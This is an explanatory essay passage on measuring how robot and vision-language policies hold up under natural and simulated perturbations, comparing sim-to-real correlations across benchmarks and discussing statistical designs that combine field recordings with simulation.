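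### From synthetic changes to natural ones

Image classification researchers faced this question earlier. A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test images that arises without anyone altering the images, for instance because the test images come from another source. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions, both synthetic and natural.

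They had to deal with the fact that better classifiers usually do better everywhere. A model that is good at reading foggy pictures may also do well on new photographs just because it is a good model. They therefore measured effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted images − accuracy expected from the model's score on ordinary images.

If classifiers that score 75% on ordinary images typically score 63% on the new photographs, a classifier that scores 75% and 66% has an effective robustness of 3 points. By this measure, robustness to synthetic changes gave little or no robustness to natural shifts. Training on much larger and more varied collections of images sometimes helped.

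In 2021, Radford and colleagues introduced the image-text model CLIP and found that it lost much less accuracy on several natural shifts than ordinary classifiers with the same score on the standard test. Fang and colleagues (2022) attributed this mainly to the variety of CLIP's training images. This fits the earlier result, and it also means that a shift for one model may not be a shift for another. Photographs that differ from everything in one classifier's curated dataset may resemble thousands of the images used to train a model on web data.

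Those experiments tested object naming, so they don't establish whether a VLM that answers correctly through simulated fog will also do so through real fog. To find out, one could use the same calculation, plotting many VLMs' accuracy on real foggy clips against their accuracy on real clear ones and checking whether the models that do well in simulated fog lie above the trend.

*LIBERO-Plus* provides similar but more limited evidence about robots. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with altered scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5 degrees. With a changed starting position, which the extra training data didn't vary, the rate rose from 21.7% to only 30.3%. If training on simulated changes helps mainly with similar changes, it matters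 a great deal how closely the simulation resembles real conditions.

### How well simulated and real results agree

For robots, researchers can compare simulation with reality directly by running the same task in both. Studies differ in how closely they match the two. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructed real work areas in a simulator and ran the same trained policies in both, with objects in matching positions. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) matched positions by overlaying the simulated starting layout on the live camera picture while a person moved the real objects until they lined up. The lowest correlation between simulated and real success rates in that study was 0.897.

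*MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares its simulated results with an existing collection of real-robot trials, so the scenes don't match one to one. *WorldComposer* (2026) and *X2Real* (2026) report comparisons for their own simulated environments.

| Study | What the comparison covers | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|---|
| *DREAM* | three policies on each of two tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| *MolmoSpaces* | picking up objects, with 752 real tasks | 0.96 |
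| *WorldComposer* | four policies, three tasks, several levels of variation | 0.91 |
| *X2Real* | one policy on general tasks | 0.96 |
| *X2Real* | the same policy with three precision tasks added | 0.74 |
| Morgan and colleagues | one kind of policy, 35 pairs of task and condition, 20 real trials each | 0.70 |

The highest correlations were calculated from the fewest points. With three policies, two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would have a correlation of 0.98 or more about 6% of the time, and would put the policies in the same order one time in six. The success rates in the reconstruction were also mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones. A constant error like this doesn't affect the correlation or the choice between policies, but it does affect estimates of risk.

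The drop in *X2Real* from 0.96 to 0.74 shows how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. The policy rarely succeeded at the precision tasks in simulation. On another task it succeeded 100% of the time in reality and 80% in simulation, but it moved its gripper differently in the two settings, so similar success rates can hide different behaviour. Such a policy might also react differently to a perturbation.

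None of this shows directly that a simulator gets the effect of perturbations right. Suppose four policies succeed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time on unperturbed inputs, both in simulation and in reality. Glare then lowers each success rate by 5 points in simulation and 15 points in reality. The correlation between simulated and real success rates over all eight pairs is still 0.98, although the simulator understates the effect of glare by a factor of three. The correlation stays high because the differences between policies are much larger than the simulator's error. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) sensibly proposes checking each kind of perturbation separately, as well as the overall ranking.

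*THE COLOSSEUM* (2024), the predecessor of Colosseum V2, made an early comparison of this sort. Researchers trained one version of the policy PerAct in simulation and another on real data. Without perturbations, their success rates differed by 6.67%. Across 14 kinds of perturbation, the simulated and real results correlated strongly for at least seven. For up to half of the perturbations, the simulated result may therefore be a poor guide to real performance.

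For the newer benchmark, Morgan and colleagues repeated five tasks on a real robot under seven conditions: no change, a different object size, four changes of colour or light, and no instruction. The policy was ACT, a fairly small model trained only on demonstrations of the tasks. Over the 35 pairs, R² was 0.49, which means that a straight line through the points accounted for about half of the variation. The line was

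simulated success = 0.86 × real success + 15.1.

The line with a slope of 0.86 predicts the simulated result from the real one, but a tester needs to predict the real result from the simulated one. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope for that prediction is 0.49 / 0.86 = 0.57, so a difference of 20 points in simulation would predict a difference of only about 11 points in the real results. Some of the scatter is due to chance, since a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 points when it comes from 20 trials.

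Morgan and colleagues put more weight on relative effects. After dividing each success rate by the rate without perturbation, they found that simulation and reality differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. This is encouraging for large effects, but an error of that size could easily hide the effect of a perturbation that reduces a policy's successes by a tenth. One of the conditions was also easy to match, because ACT seems to ignore its instructions, so removing them should have made little difference in simulation or reality.

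In the simulated part of the benchmark, π0.5's success rate fell by 87.8% of its original value when it controlled two arms and received the instruction for a different task. Part of this fall may come from obeying the new instruction, as with VLA-Fool's altered instructions, though Morgan and colleagues treat it as a severe loss of robustness. Paraphrasing the instruction produced a 63.6% fall, which is much better evidence of a weakness.

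### When several things change at once

On a real street, fog may come with darkness, a wet lens and a shaking camera. *LIBERO-Plus* tests changes in pairs, with 2,000 runs of OpenVLA-OFT for each pair. For four pairs, the table compares the measured rate with the product of the two single-change rates, which is the rate expected if the changes had independent effects.

| Pair of changes | First alone | Second alone | Product | Measured |
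|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and object layout | 82.1% | 71.8% | 58.9% | 57.2% |
| Camera and starting position | 57.3% | 39.1% | 22.4% | 19.1% |
| Background and noise | 85.8% | 71.5% | 61.3% | 51.1% |
| Camera and background | 57.3% | 85.8% | 49.1% | 37.7% |

The measured rate was below the product for all 15 pairs. Twelve of the differences are significant at the 5% level, and five would remain so after a strict correction for 15 comparisons. Multiplying the results of single-change tests would have underestimated failures by up to 11 points. These results are less erratic than those for compound changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, and they suggest that testing changes separately makes this policy look safer than it is.

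Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. Four kinds of change at six levels each, including "off", give 6⁴ = 1,296 settings. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) searches such a space for settings that do a lot of damage while keeping the inputs similar to the originals. A setting is Pareto-optimal if no other setting is at least as good on both damage and similarity and better on one. The search starts with random settings, then repeatedly keeps those closest to Pareto-optimal and recombines and alters them.

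To judge the search, Arif and colleagues also tested all 1,296 settings on four benchmarks for images, text and computer code. For an image classifier, 27 settings were Pareto-optimal, and 18 of these combined two or more changes, so testing only single changes would have missed them. The search found every Pareto-optimal setting after trying 36% to 89% of all settings, depending on the benchmark, so the saving can be small. These figures may also somewhat overstate the saving, because the researchers tuned the search on the same four benchmarks.

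The tests are meant to find "severe yet realistic" failures, but they measure realism by similarity to the original input. Thick fog changes a picture a great deal but is common in some places, while a faint pattern of noise may barely change the picture and never occur in practice. The results also depend on which similarity measure is used. With structural similarity, 6 of the 27 optimal settings combined three or four changes, compared with 16 under a measure that compares whole collections of images.

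If the search weighed damage against how often each combination occurs in use, instead of against similarity, it would look for the combinations that contribute most to the expected failure rate. Someone would still have to measure those frequencies. Arif and colleagues didn't test a VLM, so it's also unclear how useful the search would be for one.

### Must causes be isolated under control?

Simulation can isolate causes, as the example of fog at night suggests, but it is not the only way to do so. A staged physical trial also controls the cause, with real objects and a real camera. Ordinary recordings sometimes come close. For example, a car that drives the same road in both directions at sunset faces the glare one way and has it behind the other way, with similar traffic and weather. Such comparisons are useful, but they exist only for some factors, and another difference, such as the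 view in the opposite direction, can always interfere.

Field data are the only source for f(c), and they can contain problems that no designer thought of, such as a spider's web across the lens. But they are a poor source for rare conditions. If a model makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that a model fails less than 1% of the time in thick fog therefore takes about 300 foggy clips without an error. In a city where thick fog makes up 0.5% of the driving, that means collecting about 60,000 clips. People would also have to supply the correct answers for the foggy ones.

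Field data also describe past conditions. If the operator installs new cameras or expands into the mountains, how often each condition occurs and how often the model fails under it may both change. A simulator can give a first estimate before field data from the new setup are available.

I would use both kinds of evidence, since each supplies a different part of the formula. Recordings from use are the right source for the frequencies, and a controlled test is usually the only practical source for failure rates under rare or dangerous conditions. However, the controlled test can't establish that its own conditions are realistic.

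### Designs that use both

A good combined study starts with recordings. They show which conditions occur, how strong they are and which occur together, and the tester can use them to set the ranges of the simulated changes. The study of street photographs did part of this by fitting its simulated fog to real fog. When the model fails on a recording, the tester can rebuild the scene in a simulator and remove one factor at a time. For example, if the model missed a pedestrian at dusk in the rain, rerunning the scene once without the rain and once in daylight would suggest whether the rain or the low light caused the error.

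The next step is to repeat a sample of the simulated tests in reality. *PolaRiS* (2025) set up six pairs of matching real and simulated environments at two institutions for this purpose. For a perturbation study, each pair would need to include the scene with and without the change, so that the comparison covers the change's effect. The sample should favour the conditions that contribute most to the estimated risk, since errors matter most there.

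Paired trials can also correct a simulator's results. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a design of this type, which combines many simulated trials with a smaller set run in both worlds. In its simplest form, the estimate is

success in all simulated trials + (real success − simulated success in the paired trials).

Suppose a robot succeeds in 72% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds 62 times in reality and 70 times in simulation. Simulation overstates success by 8 percentage points on the pairs, so the corrected estimate is 72 − 8 = 64%. The correction is fair only if the 100 pairs are a random sample of the conditions in the large set and those conditions occur in the same proportions as in real use.

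How much this correction helps depends on whether the same trials succeed in simulation and in reality. Let ρ be the correlation between paired real and simulated outcomes. If the success rates are equal and the simulated set is very large, the correction multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ), compared with using the 100 real trials alone. With ρ = 0.8 the factor is 0.4, so 100 pairs are as informative as 250 real trials. With ρ below 0.5 the factor is above 1, and adding the simulator makes the estimate less precise unless the formula gives the simulated results less weight.

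This ρ is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes on individual trials, whereas the correlation in the earlier table is between policies' success rates. A simulator can rank policies correctly and still mispredict which trials will succeed. Policies that choose their actions partly at random lower ρ, because their random choices differ between the simulated and real runs. A team that plans to run fewer real trials should therefore measure ρ in a pilot before deciding how many to cut.
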